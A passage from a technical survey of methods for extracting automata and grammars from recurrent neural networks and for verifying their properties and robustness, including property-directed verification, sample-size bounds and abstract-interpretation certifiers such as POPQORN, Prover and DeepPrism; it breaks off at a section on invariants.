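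In a second study, the guide allowed only numbers between 0 and 1. Carrasco and colleagues drew 10,000 numbers from GPT-2 and 10,000 from the PDFA. When the model wrote one digit at a time, statistical tests found no significant difference between the two samples. When it could use all 994 of its numeric symbols, the samples matched in a coarse comparison with ten bins but differed clearly in finer tests. A PDFA can replace sampling from the model for some questions, but researchers have to check this for each set of constraints.

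### When no finite automaton is enough

Weights do not solve the problem of nested brackets. The weighted automata of Okudono and colleagues, for example, handled only two levels of nesting. Describing brackets nested to any depth requires a context-free grammar, which is a set of rules for replacing symbols with strings. One grammar for balanced brackets has two rules, which replace the symbol X with either (X)X or the empty word.

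In *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2021), Yellin and Weiss obtain context-free grammars from the intermediate DFAs that L* produces. For a network trained on brackets, each DFA tends to handle one more level of nesting than the last. The DFA for depth k has a state for each depth from 0 to k, plus a rejecting state. The next DFA adds a state for depth k + 1. An opening bracket leads from the depth-k state to the new one, and a closing bracket leads back. Each step adds the same pattern, so a rule that allows another copy of it inside the last one generates the whole sequence.

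A pattern rule set is a collection of such rules. The algorithm recovers the set by comparing successive DFAs, then translates it into a grammar. Pattern rule sets cover several variants of the Dyck languages, which consist of balanced brackets of one or more types. Every context-free language can be derived from a Dyck language by intersecting it with a regular language and renaming or deleting symbols, but this does not mean pattern rule sets cover every context-free language.

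Yellin and Weiss designed the algorithm to tolerate noise in the DFAs, since L* eventually begins to record a network's mistakes. For example, the GRU in the previous section accepted an unbalanced word after L* had worked through eight levels of nesting. A grammar inferred from the earlier DFAs would reject that word and would be correct at a depth of 1,000. It describes the rule that the network approximates, without the network's mistakes.

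Barbot and colleagues (2021) extract grammars by learning tree automata. A tree automaton reads a tree from the leaves to the root and gives each node a state that depends on the node's symbol and its children's states. If the trees show how a grammar builds its words, the states correspond to the grammar's symbols and the transitions to its rules.

This makes L* usable again because trees fall into fewer classes than prefixes do. The prefixes (, ((, (((, … of balanced words all belong to different classes, since each needs a different number of closing brackets. But any balanced piece can replace any other without affecting whether the whole word balances, so all balanced pieces form a single class. The table has a row for each piece and a column for each context, where a context is a tree with a gap for the piece.

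However, the network reads words rather than trees. If the alphabet specifies which symbols act as opening and closing brackets, every balanced word has only one tree, and the learner can answer a membership query about a tree by running the network on its word. Without these brackets, one word may have many trees, and the network's output does not determine which of them the grammar should generate.

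## Checking a property through a learned automaton

Someone who deploys a network may only need to know whether it obeys one rule. A specification automaton A is a DFA that accepts exactly the words the rule permits. A network R satisfies the specification if A accepts every word that R accepts, written L(R) ⊆ L(A). A word that R accepts and A rejects is a violation.

*Analysis of recurrent neural networks via property-directed verification of surrogate models* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that should recognise valid XML, a text format built from nested tags. Valid documents do not form a regular language, so no DFA can check them completely. But a DFA can check that every opening tag has a matching closing tag somewhere after it. It only tracks which tag names still need a closing tag, so two tag names need four states. This DFA rejects `<book><author></author><author></book>`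 because nothing closes the second author tag. It accepts `<book><author><author></author></book>`, which is also invalid, since it lets one closing tag match both author tags. A network can therefore satisfy the specification and still accept invalid documents.

A network that rejects everything satisfies every specification of this kind. The opposite rule requires the network to accept every word in some regular set P. The same procedures can check this rule if the user inverts the network's answers and uses a DFA for the words outside P as the specification.

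### How many random words are enough

The simplest procedure, which Khmelnitsky and colleagues call statistical model checking, runs the network on random words and stops at the first violation. If it finds none among n words, it reports that the network satisfies the property.

To choose n, let p be the probability that a random word is a violation. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result from 1963, states that the share of violations in the sample differs from p by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a permitted failure probability γ and solving for n gives

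n = ln(2/γ) / (2ε²)

For ε = γ = 0.01, that is 5.298/0.0002, or about 26,500 words.

This is far more than the procedure needs. Hoeffding's inequality covers estimates of any share, but the procedure reports success only when it has seen no violations. As in Angluin's test, if p is at least ε, the probability that none of the n words is a violation is at most (1 − ε)^n, so ln(1/γ)/ε words are enough, or about 460 for ε = γ = 0.01. The gap widens as ε shrinks, because Hoeffding's formula divides by ε² and the simpler one by ε. At ε = γ = 0.0005, the values in the main experiments below, Hoeffding's formula requires 16.6 million words and the simpler formula about 15,200.

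The 2021 conference version of the paper, *Property-Directed Verification and Robustness Certification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, and the journal version both give Hoeffding's formula correctly in their algorithms, but the proof in the journal version swaps ε and γ. The swap makes no difference when ε = γ, but with ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.05 it gives a sample size of 1,520 words instead of 1.8 million. If 0.1% of all words violate the property, a sample of 1,520 would miss every violation 22% of the time, well above the permitted 5%.

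"Property satisfied" therefore means that violations are probably rare among random words, which can be true even of a very bad network. In the XML example with two tag names and random words of average length 99, only about one random word in 700 is a properly nested document with a single outer tag. Suppose a faulty network also accepts about one word in 700, and all the words it accepts violate the property. Then p is about 0.14%, so the property counts as satisfied for ε = 0.01, and a test of 460 words finds no violation about half the time.

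### Checking an extracted automaton

Another procedure first extracts a DFA from the network, using any of the methods in the earlier sections, and then compares the DFA with the specification. A program can do this by searching for a reachable pair of states in which the extracted DFA accepts and the specification rejects. The answer is certain for the DFA but may be wrong for the network, because the DFA may lack a violation that the network has or contain one that the network does not.

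Mayr, Yovine and Visca (2021) give an example of false violations in *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained an LSTM on the action sequences of a cruise controller, and it classified 99.91% of 16,000 test sequences correctly. The rule was that a brake action may occur only if the driver has accelerated since the previous brake action. Seven extractions finished within the time limit, and five of the resulting DFAs broke the rule. But the network rejected every counterexample the model checker produced from them. Mayr and colleagues then drew two million random sequences for each of the five DFAs and found no rule-breaking sequence that both the DFA and the network accepted.

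### Checking every hypothesis on the way

Khmelnitsky and colleagues avoid false violations by moving the check inside the learning loop. Their method, property-directed verification (PDV), adapts a technique called black-box checking, which Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis published in 2002 for finite-state systems. It works as follows:

1. L* queries the network and proposes a DFA, H.
2. A model checker searches for a word that H accepts and the specification A rejects.
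3. If there is such a word, the method runs the network on it. If the network accepts, the word is a violation and the method stops. If the network rejects, H is wrong about the word, and L* uses it as a counterexample to build a new DFA.
4. If there is no such word, the method tests random words, looking for one that the network accepts and H rejects. L* uses any such word as a counterexample. If none turns up, the method reports that the network satisfies the property.

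Suppose the rule is Tomita language 4, so the network must not accept any word that contains 000. Suppose also that the faulty network rejects only words that end in 000, so it accepts again after the next 1. L* queries the empty word, 0 and 1, and proposes a DFA that accepts everything. The model checker finds 000, the shortest word that this DFA accepts and the rule forbids. The network rejects 000, so L* receives it as a counterexample.

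L* now extends its table as in the earlier run on this language, except that the row for 0001 equals the row for the empty word. In the new four-state DFA, reading a 1 after 000 therefore leads back to the starting state. The model checker finds 0001, the network accepts it, and the method reports a violation after running the network on 19 different words, none of them chosen at random.

Any violation that PDV reports is real, because the network accepts the word and the specification rejects it. A "property satisfied" verdict is again statistical. When PDV returns it, H accepts no word that A rejects, so any violation must be a word that the network accepts and H rejects. The last random test showed that such words are probably rare. This argument holds even if H accepts words that the network rejects, so H can be much simpler than an accurate copy of the network.

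The published proof covers only the last test, but a run may include many tests, and each is another chance to pass a bad hypothesis. The experiments avoid this problem by using Angluin's formula, which accounts for all the tests in a run. PDV may also never stop, because the network's language may not be regular.

### Results on networks trained on random automata

Khmelnitsky and colleagues compared the three procedures on 30 LSTMs. They trained each on a random DFA with up to 30 states and five symbols, and kept only networks with more than 95% accuracy on the training set. To make specifications, they turned some of the DFA's rejecting states into accepting ones, giving 138 specifications in total. A network that had learned its DFA perfectly would satisfy all of its specifications. Each run had ten minutes, with ε = γ = 0.0005:

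| Procedure | Specifications with a violation found | Average time | Average length of violation | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 122 | 92 s | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extraction, then model checking | 30 | 444 s | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| PDV | 109 | 21 s | 11 | 28,318 |

Extraction did badly because it used its time to reproduce details of the network that were irrelevant to the specification. Its final DFAs averaged 319 states, compared with 26 for PDV.

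Random testing is closer to PDV in speed than the average times suggest. Hoeffding's formula required it to test 16.6 million words, which would take about an hour and a half at its average speed. The 16 runs that found no violation therefore probably ran for the full ten minutes, which would account for about 70 seconds of the 92-second average. PDV has a clearer advantage in the violations it finds, which are ten times shorter and so easier to diagnose.

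Random testing also found violations of at least 13 specifications for which PDV found none. Since PDV took only 21 seconds on average, at most four of its runs can have reached the time limit. In at least nine cases, therefore, it wrongly reported that the network satisfied the property. The guarantee allows for this, since it permits violations with a probability below 0.0005.

The choice of random words in step 4 strongly affects how many violations PDV finds. In a separate comparison with a five-minute limit, it found 94 when it drew each symbol at random, 109 when it drew both accepted and rejected words from the current DFA, and only 30 when it favoured words whose score was close to the network's threshold. However, drawing words from the DFA weakens the meaning of "satisfied", because the words then come from a distribution that changes with every hypothesis rather than from a fixed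 population of inputs.

### From one violation to a family

A violation found through a DFA often passes through a loop, and repeating the loop gives more candidate violations. In the example with 0001, the state after 000 has a loop on the symbol 0, so the DFA also accepts 00001, 000001 and so on. These strings all contain 000, and running the network on them shows which are real violations.

In one experiment, PDV found the violation abcee, and the DFA had a loop that reads abce. Khmelnitsky and colleagues ran the network on abce repeated n times and followed by e, for every n from 1 to 100. All 100 words were violations. They call such a pattern a faulty flow, and automated the search for it:

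1. Combine H and A into one automaton whose states are pairs of their states.
2. Split the violation into a beginning and an end at every possible point, and look for loops that start from the pair of states reached there.
3. Insert each loop n times between the beginning and the end, for n from 1 to 100, and run the network on the results.
4. Report a faulty flow if more than 20 of the words are violations.

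This produced a faulty flow for 81 of the 109 violations. The threshold is lenient, since up to 79 of the 100 words may be harmless, and the result doesn't extend to repetitions beyond the hundredth. Even so, such a pattern is more useful to a developer than one random word of 111 symbols.

Another experiment used records of who met whom, and when, in places such as schools and hospitals. Seven networks learned to recognise contact sequences, in which each person meets the next and the meetings happen in chronological order. Such sequences matter for tracing infections. The specification ignored the times and required only that each person had met the next at some point. The networks averaged 99% accuracy in testing, but PDV found a violation in each of them in 0.4 seconds on average, using DFAs with two states. Every violation was a sequence of two people. Random testing was about as fast,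 but its violations had between two and seven people for six of the networks and 71 for the seventh.

These short violations may be weak evidence of how the networks handle normal inputs. The valid training sequences had lengths between 5 and 15, and the invalid ones were broken versions of valid ones, so the networks were never trained on a sequence of two people.

### Small changes to a word

A network is robust around a word if small changes to the word do not change the network's output. Khmelnitsky and colleagues measure changes by the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two words of equal length differ, or by the edit distance, which also allows insertions and deletions. If L is a regular set of words, the words within distance r of L also form a regular set. A DFA for this neighbourhood can therefore serve as a specification, and PDV can check whether the network accepts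 the whole neighbourhood. Testing every word in the neighbourhood is often impractical, since a word of 100 symbols over two letters has about 79 million neighbours within Hamming distance 5.

The experiments compared PDV with two sampling methods, using ε = γ = 0.01 and distances from 1 to 5. On two simple regular languages, PDV took 15.7 seconds on average, compared with 24.0 seconds for sampling by changing the word at random and 32.5 seconds for sampling words from an automaton for the neighbourhood. On networks that had learned a communication protocol and an online shop, where the only permitted change was to insert a dummy symbol, PDV usually took 10 to 20 seconds, while sampling times grew with the length of the word. All the networks had 100% accuracy, and all three methods certified them as robust, so the experiments compare speed but don't show how well PDV finds harmful changes.

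The formal guarantee also depends heavily on where the test words come from. Khmelnitsky and colleagues call a network robust if a random word has a probability below ε of being a neighbour that the network rejects. If the random word can be any word, every network passes. In the example above, the 79 million neighbours have a combined probability below 10⁻²⁴ when the average word length is 99. The guarantee is useful only if the test words come from the neighbourhood, as they did in the two sampling methods.

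Wang and colleagues had used automata to check robustness in 2018, but their DFA had a different role. Changing one symbol can change a word's correct label, so a network is sometimes right to change its answer. For each 200-symbol test word, they generated the roughly 500 words one edit away and used a DFA to discard those with a different correct label. If the network changed its answer on any of the remaining words, it was not robust around the test word.

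The robustness check covered five kinds of network on Tomita languages 3, 4 and 7. It left out the other four languages because making one edit to an accepted word in them almost always makes the word invalid. An Elman network was robust for only 4% of the accepted words of language 3. In every other case the figure was at least 96%. The check covers all the neighbours of each test word, so it gives a definite answer for that word.

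These results used the true DFA of each language. Wang and colleagues propose using an extracted DFA when the true one is unknown, but this depends on the extraction being correct. Across 130 extractions per language from second-order networks, they recovered the correct DFA 75% of the time on average, but only 50% of the time for language 3. In a separate test with four training labels flipped, DFAs extracted with 20 clusters had a fidelity of at least 89% for most networks, but only 40% for one type of network on language 7, even though that network had 99% accuracy.

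Even a DFA that reproduces the network exactly would not solve the problem, because it would also reproduce the network's mistakes, and comparing the two would never reveal them. This check can find errors only where the DFA and the network differ, and without the true language the user cannot tell which one is wrong.

### Learning the set of violations

Mayr and colleagues use L* to learn the set of violations instead of the network's language. To answer a membership query, their method runs the network on the word and answers yes if the network accepts the word and the property forbids it. L* then builds a DFA that approximates the set of all violations.

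If this DFA accepts any word, the network certainly violates the property. An accepting state can exist only if some entry in L*'s table is 1, and the word for that entry is a violation that the network has accepted. The other words the DFA accepts are predicted violations. If the DFA accepts nothing and passes the final random test, violations are probably rare.

This approach needs only a program that checks whether a single word satisfies the property, not a model checker or an automaton for the property, so the property can be a non-regular language or another network. Mayr and colleagues trained one network on Tomita language 5 and another on part of that language. Both passed the check that they accept only words in language 5. L* then learned the set of words on which the two networks disagreed, which showed that the second network rejects the empty word.

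The learned DFA can also help explain an error. In a new experiment with the online shop, Mayr and colleagues added forbidden sequences to the training data. The network had 100% accuracy on 16,000 test sequences, but the method found that it let customers buy from an empty cart. The DFA of violations showed that this could happen whenever a customer viewed the product list in an open session. Finding the first violation of this rule took 0.7 to 3.9 seconds on average, depending on the settings. Learning the whole DFA of violations took 103 to 191 seconds, several times longer than extracting a DFA of the network itself.

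Another network had learned to recognise normal logs from a file storage system. Thirteen types of message never appeared in its training logs, so Mayr and colleagues checked whether it classified every log containing one of them as abnormal. It had done so throughout a test set of 33,600 samples. But the method found logs containing such a message that the network accepted as normal, and the DFA showed that the message could be among the first two entries.

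When the method finds no violation, it has done little more than random testing. If the empty word and the single symbols are not violations, L* first proposes a DFA that accepts no words, and one random test decides whether to stop. PDV has more information at this point, because its DFA describes the network and the model checker can derive suspicious words from it.

Much can depend on this one test. Mayr and colleagues took a network trained on two types of brackets, with 99.6% accuracy, and checked it five times against the bracket language with ε = δ = 0.005. One run found a violation. The running times indicate that the other four stopped within a few hundredths of a second without finding any.

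## Bounding the outputs of a recurrent network on inputs of fixed length

The procedures in the previous section can find violations, but when they find none, their verdict rests on random tests. Abstract interpretation can give a proof instead, and it is easiest to apply when all inputs have the same length T. Writing out the update rule T times, which is known as unrolling, turns the recurrent network into a feed-forward network with T layers:

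h_1 = f(h_0, x_1), h_2 = f(h_1, x_2), …, h_T = f(h_(T-1), x_T)

The layers share the same weights, and each receives the next element of the input sequence. The analysis propagates a region of input sequences through the layers one by one, up to the scores of the output layer.

Most of this work is about robustness, as in the previous section, but the inputs are now sequences of real-valued vectors, such as pixel values or sound features, so there are infinitely many possible changes. A network that gives the sequence x_1 … x_T the label c is robust around that sequence if the score for c stays above all other scores whenever each coordinate of each x_t changes by at most ε.

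*POPQORN* (Ko, Lyu and colleagues, 2019) points out that finding the largest ε for which no perturbation of size up to ε changes the label is NP-hard, even for feed-forward ReLU networks. Verifiers therefore compute a certified radius, the largest ε for which they can prove robustness. This radius may be much smaller than the true limit.

### Two steps by hand

Take a network with one hidden unit and the rule

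h_t = ReLU(0.5 h_(t-1) + x_t)

with h_0 = 0. Its output layer reads both hidden states and gives the label "rising" if h_2 − h_1 is positive. For the input 1, 1 the states are 1 and 1.5, so the label is "rising". Let ε be 0.25, so that each input lies between 0.75 and 1.25.

With intervals, h_1 lies in [0.75, 1.25]. Halving this and adding x_2 puts h_2 in [1.125, 1.875]. The difference h_2 − h_1 then lies in [1.125 − 1.25, 1.875 − 0.75], which is [−0.125, 1.125]. This interval contains negative numbers, so the analysis can't certify the label.

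The value −0.125 is a false alarm. The box does not keep the dependence between the two steps, so this value combines the smallest h_2 with the largest h_1, even though h_2 can only be that small when h_1 is small too.

A zonotope keeps it by writing each value as a centre plus multiples of shared noise symbols, each of which ranges from −1 to 1. With e_1 for the change in the first input and e_2 for the change in the second, the states are

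h_1 = 1 + 0.25 e_1

h_2 = 1.5 + 0.125 e_1 + 0.25 e_2

Subtracting h_1 from h_2 gives 0.5 − 0.125 e_1 + 0.25 e_2, which lies between 0.125 and 0.875, so the label is safe. Substituting linear bounds gives the same result, since h_2 − h_1 = x_2 − 0.5 x_1.

This calculation is exact because the argument of ReLU is always positive here. If the argument v can take any value in an interval [l, u] with l < 0 < u, no single line describes ReLU. The usual method encloses it between two parallel lines with slope u/(u − l), one through the origin and the other higher by −lu/(u − l). For the interval [−1, 1], ReLU(v) lies between 0.5v and 0.5v + 0.5. A zonotope represents the gap of 0.5 with a new noise symbol, so the number of symbols grows from step to step unless the analysis merges some of them.

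### Carrying linear bounds back to the input

POPQORN, the method of Ko and colleagues, was the first to give guaranteed bounds for Elman networks, LSTMs and GRUs. For an Elman network, it finds an upper bound on a score as follows:

1. Compute an interval for the argument of every activation function, starting with the first step.
2. On each interval, find one line above the activation function and one below it.
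3. Write the score as a weighted sum of the coordinates of h_T. Replace each coordinate with its upper line if its weight is positive and with its lower line if it is negative. The result is a linear bound in terms of h_(T-1) and x_T.
4. Repeat the replacement for h_(T-1), h_(T-2) and so on, until only the inputs remain.

The final bound has the form k + a_1·x_1 + … + a_T·x_T. Its largest value over all permitted changes is its value at the original input plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of all the coefficients. Lower bounds work the same way with the lines exchanged. The user can also allow changes at one step only, which Ko and colleagues consider important for text, where an attacker may want to alter a single word.

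### The products inside an LSTM

An LSTM multiplies its gates by other quantities that also depend on the input. Each gate is computed with the sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), so an analysis has to bound the products σ(x)·tanh(y), for new content and for the hidden state, and σ(x)·y, for the old memory. Because each product depends on two variables, its graph is a surface, and the bounds are planes above and below it over the rectangle of possible values of x and y, rather than two lines.

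The surface of σ(x)·tanh(y) is twisted. Increasing x raises the product when y is positive and lowers it when y is negative, so a plane that follows the surface closely for one sign of y departs from it for the other. When x ranges from 0 to 2 and y from −1 to 1, the product is 0.381 at the corner (0, 1) and −0.671 at (2, −1). The centre of the rectangle lies midway between these corners, so any plane below the surface has a height of at most −0.145 there. By the same argument with the other two corners, any plane above the surface has a height of at least 0.145 at the centre. The two planes are therefore at least 0.29 apart there. A box is much looser, with a gap of 1.34 everywhere.

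*Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) notes that the best planes have no closed formula, unlike the best lines for ReLU, sigmoid or tanh. POPQORN searched for them by gradient-based optimisation, which is slow and may not find the best plane. Cert-RNN (Du and colleagues, 2021) used zonotopes instead. According to *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), Cert-RNN obtained tighter bounds than POPQORN by using tangents to sigmoid and tanh and by treating different cases of the product separately.

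Prover, the verifier of Ryou and colleagues, finds a lower plane in two stages. It first samples 100 random points in the rectangle and uses linear programming, a method for optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints, to find the plane that lies below the surface at all these points with the smallest total distance to it. This plane may still cut through the surface between the points, so Prover then computes the exact minimum of the surface minus the plane. The minimum can only occur at a corner of the rectangle or where a derivative is zero, which leaves few candidates to check. Prover makes the bound sound by lowering the plane by the largest amount it rises above the surface.

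The plane closest to the surface does not always give the largest final margin between the labels. Prover can therefore compute five candidate planes, one from points in the whole rectangle and four from points in triangular parts of it. Each candidate is sound on the whole rectangle, and so is any weighted average of them. Prover then uses gradient descent to choose the weights for each product that make the margin as large as possible.

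Ryou and colleagues compared Prover with POPQORN on ten images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They cut each image into seven slices and fed these to an LSTM with 32 units. POPQORN took 2,160 seconds per image to bound the effect of changes to the first slice, while Prover took 65 seconds with single planes and 348 seconds with weighted planes. Both versions of Prover also certified larger changes than POPQORN at every slice.

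They also showed that intervals lose precision on speech. Before a recording reaches the LSTM, a program squares its frequency components and takes logarithms. Using intervals instead of linear bounds for just these two operations reduced the share of certified recordings from 86% to 61% at a noise level of −90 decibels, and from 70% to 20% at −80.

### Truncated prisms

The two planes and the four sides of the rectangle enclose a solid, which Lin and colleagues call a truncated rectangular prism. Its volume is the area of the rectangle times the distance between the planes at the centre. Their verifier, DeepPrism, chooses planes that minimise a weighted sum of this distance and a measure of how steeply the planes tilt. It uses the tilt measure in place of the prism's surface area.

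Lin and colleagues compared DeepPrism with Prover and with RNN-Guard, a 2023 method that uses a refinement of zonotopes. In the following results for MNIST, all three used a single pair of planes or its equivalent, and every pixel could change by 0.012, or about three of 255 grey levels on the usual scale from 0 to 1:

| Slices | LSTM | RNN-Guard: certified | Prover: certified | DeepPrism: certified | Prover: time | DeepPrism: time |
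|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 layer, 32 units | 40% | 45% | 83% | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |
| 4 | 2 layers, 32 units | 25% | 49% | 68% | 3.0 s | 3.6 s |
| 4 | 3 layers, 32 units | 20% | 25% | 59% | 4.6 s | 5.3 s |
| 4 | 1 layer, 128 units | 62% | 86% | 93% | 5.5 s | 6.2 s |
| 7 | 1 layer, 32 units | 7% | 14% | 53% | 2.7 s | 3.0 s |

The gains were smaller on other datasets. On film reviews, where each coordinate of a word vector could change by 0.07, the certified share rose from 48% with Prover to 59% with DeepPrism. On a dataset of 35 spoken commands, it rose only from 44% to 46% at −100 decibels.

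The tilt term is probably responsible for most of the improvement, although Lin and colleagues attribute it to optimising the two planes together. Every term of their objective and every constraint involves only one of the planes, so optimising them separately would give the same result. Without the tilt term, their objective is nearly the same as Prover's, because the total distance to the sample points depends only on the plane's height at the points' average, which is close to the centre. Flatter planes have smaller coefficients, which may help because an analysis multiplies these coefficients from step to step.

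Combining several planes helps both verifiers and reduces the difference between them. For the two-layer network and a change of 0.014, DeepPrism certified 72% of images with planes from four triangles, 93% with four smaller rectangles, and 96% with 16 rectangles. Using 16 rectangles took about 39 seconds, twice as long as using four.

The speech results cover only very small changes. A level of −100 decibels means that no sample of the recording changes by more than 1/100,000 of the loudest sample, which is too small a change for a 16-bit recording to represent. At −80 decibels, where changes can be ten times larger, both verifiers certified only 3% of the spoken commands.

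### Splitting uncertain units

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem into cases. If the argument of a ReLU lies in [−1, 1], one case assumes it is at least 0 and the other assumes it is at most 0. ReLU is linear in each case, so the gap of 0.5 disappears. The label is safe if the verifier can certify both cases. But splitting n units can produce 2^n cases, and an unrolled network may have uncertain units at every step.

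*Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) uses SHAP scores to choose which units to split. SHAP assigns each quantity that went into a model's output a share of that output. The method scores each hidden unit at each time step by its contribution to the correct label, discards units whose interval does not contain zero, and keeps the five with the highest scores. It splits the earliest of these first, because a tighter bound at an early step also tightens the bounds at all later steps. After each split, it recomputes the bounds for the remaining steps.

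In one illustration, the correct label's score is at least 0.18 and the best competitor's is at most 0.21, so certification fails. Splitting one unit at the first step into two cases changes these bounds to 0.23 and 0.19 in one case and to 0.27 and 0.17 in the other. The correct label scores higher in both cases, so it is certified.

Sigmoid and tanh remain nonlinear on both sides of zero, so for LSTMs, Lin and Hong split the interval at the point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines. This never makes the enclosure looser, because leaving the interval unsplit is one of the options.

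Their experiments used 50 sequences from each dataset. They raised ε in steps of 0.001 until POPQORN's bounds failed, then tried splitting at that value. CIFAR10 consists of small photographs, which they cut into strips, and MNIST Stroke records the pen movements behind handwritten digits. The numbers of sequences that splitting certified after the original bounds had failed were:

| Dataset | Steps | ReLU, 16 units | tanh, 16 units | ReLU, 64 units | tanh, 64 units |
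|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 8 | 24 of 43 | 35 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| CIFAR10 | 32 | 18 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 12 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| MNIST Stroke | 30 | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| MNIST Stroke | 45 | 5 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 3 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

For an LSTM with eight units, splitting recovered 38 of 49 MNIST images when each was cut into two slices, but only 15 of 50 when each was cut into seven. A fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of the total error as sequences get longer.

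A success in these experiments means only that the certified radius grew by at least one step of 0.001, so the improvement may be small. Lin and Hong bound each label's score separately and then compare the bounds, which loses the dependence between scores just as the box in the worked example lost the dependence between states. Prover bounds the difference between two scores directly, and doing the same here might certify some of the sequences without splitting. The experiments do not compare SHAP with a simpler way of choosing units, such as taking those with the widest intervals, so the benefit of using SHAP scores is unclear.

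### Sets that follow ReLU exactly

Other researchers changed the shape of the region. A star set, as *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023) defines it, consists of all vectors

c + α_1 v_1 + … + α_m v_m

whose coefficients α satisfy a given condition, usually a list of linear inequalities. If the only condition is that each coefficient lies between −1 and 1, the star is a zonotope. Extra inequalities let it take shapes that a zonotope cannot.

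Stars suit ReLU networks because the two operations these networks need, multiplying by a weight matrix and cutting a set along a plane, take little computation. The multiplication changes only c and the vectors v_i, and the cut only adds an inequality. *NNV* (2020), which describes a verification tool built on stars, gives this as their advantage over polyhedra. To apply ReLU exactly, an analysis cuts the star where the unit's argument is 0, leaves the positive part unchanged, and sets the coordinate to 0 in the negative part. Each unit whose argument can take either sign can therefore double the number of stars. An approximate version keeps a single star and encloses the graph of ReLU in a triangle.

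Tran and colleagues applied stars to recurrent networks in 2023. The same year, the work on audio classifiers extended the NNV tool to LSTMs, and *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* extended it to time series of varying length.

A hybrid zonotope can describe all the pieces together. It has ordinary noise symbols between −1 and 1, binary symbols that are either −1 or 1, and linear equations that connect the symbols. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) use one binary symbol for each uncertain ReLU to select which side of zero its input is on. The resulting set is exact, and nine binary symbols can describe up to 512 pieces.

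Zhang and Xu study control systems in which one recurrent network models a machine and another controls it, so each output becomes the next input. They compute the set of all pairs of a starting state and the state it leads to after t steps. Restricting the first member of the pairs to the permitted starting states gives the states the system can reach in t steps. If some of these are unsafe, restricting the second member to the unsafe region gives the starting states that lead there.

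The user sets a maximum number of binary symbols to limit the computation. Zhang and Xu rank the uncertain ReLUs at all steps by the area of the triangle that would enclose each one, −lu/2, and treat those with the largest areas exactly and the rest approximately. Raising the limit never makes the set larger, and a high enough limit makes it exact.

Their main example has two carts connected by springs, with a four-unit network for the physics and an eight-unit network for the controller. Three ReLUs were uncertain for the second state and nine for the fifth. The method does not build an unrolled network, but its sets still grow with every uncertain ReLU. Checking whether a set meets the unsafe region requires optimising over the binary symbols, which can take exponential time.

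### How error grows with length

An error made at one step enters the next step through the recurrent weights. Suppose that each step adds an error of δ to the width of the bounds and multiplies the existing error by g. After T steps the error is

δ (1 + g + g² + … + g^(T-1))

With δ = 0.01 and g = 1.2, this is about 0.13 after seven steps and about 17 after 32. With g = 0.8, it never exceeds 0.05. In practice, δ also grows, because wider intervals leave larger gaps between the lines or planes. Ryou and colleagues saw the effect on LSTMs with 32 units. For a change of 0.01 in every pixel, Prover with weighted planes certified 91% of MNIST images cut into four slices but only 63% of those cut into seven.

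The factor g describes the bounds, which can behave very differently from the network. In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) measured the behaviour of each for LSTMs and GRUs trained to classify film reviews. On a typical review, the network brought nearby hidden states closer together, while the interval calculation widened the bounds by a factor of 1.2 to 2.3 per word.

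The networks in these studies are small, and most of the sequences are short:

| Study | Inputs | Length | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryou and colleagues | motion sensor data | up to 6 seconds, in half-second windows | LSTM, 4 layers of 256 units |
| Ryou and colleagues | spoken digits | 14.7 steps on average | LSTM, 2 layers of 32 units |
| Lin and colleagues | handwritten digits | 4 or 7 steps | LSTM, up to 3 layers of 32 units or 1 layer of 128 |
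| Lin and Hong | pen strokes | 30 to 45 steps | 1 layer of 16 to 128 units, ReLU or tanh |
| Zhang and Xu | positions and speeds of two carts | 5 steps | ReLU, layers of 4 and 8 units |
| Xie and Alanwar | film reviews | one changed word, up to 1,024 words before the end | LSTM or GRU, 2 layers of width 64 |

Xie and Alanwar reached much greater lengths by changing only one word vector and moving it gradually further from the end of the text. With boxes, the certified radius fell to about a ten-thousandth of its initial value within 16 words and to zero by 128 words. Zonotopes with up to 2,048 noise symbols kept at least a tenth of the initial radius on most reviews up to a distance of 128 words for the GRU and 512 for the LSTM. At 1,024 words they still certified some change on every review, though for the GRU it was always less than a tenth of the initial radius. Allowing more noise symbols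 increased these distances.

Linear bounds also avoided the collapse, but they were slow to compute. Xie and Alanwar used CROWN, which carries bounds backwards as POPQORN does. At a distance of 64 words, CROWN kept at least a tenth of the initial radius on all 20 reviews they tried per network, but each bound took nearly three minutes. A variant that needs less computation because it uses boxes for the intermediate steps certified nothing at that distance.

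Certifying robustness to a tiny change in one word vector is also much easier than certifying robustness to a realistic attack on a text. When Xie and Alanwar allowed every word to be replaced by a synonym, box bounds certified none of the reviews for any normally trained network. Their attacks changed the predicted label on about half of the reviews, so the true share of robust reviews could be from zero to about 50%.

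## Bounds that hold for inputs of every length

A proof for sequences of 32 steps does not cover step 33. An analysis can cover every length by finding an invariant, a region of hidden states that the network never leaves once inside, whatever permitted input it receives. If the invariant contains the initial state h_0, it also contains every later state, so any property that holds throughout the region holds for inputs of every length.

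The one-coordinate network h_t = tanh(0.5 h_(t-1) + 2 x_t − 1) has the invariant [−1, 1] because all values of tanh lie in that interval. This invariant was enough to show that the network accepts every word ending in 1. For most networks and properties, an analysis has to compute the invariant.

### Fixpoints and widening

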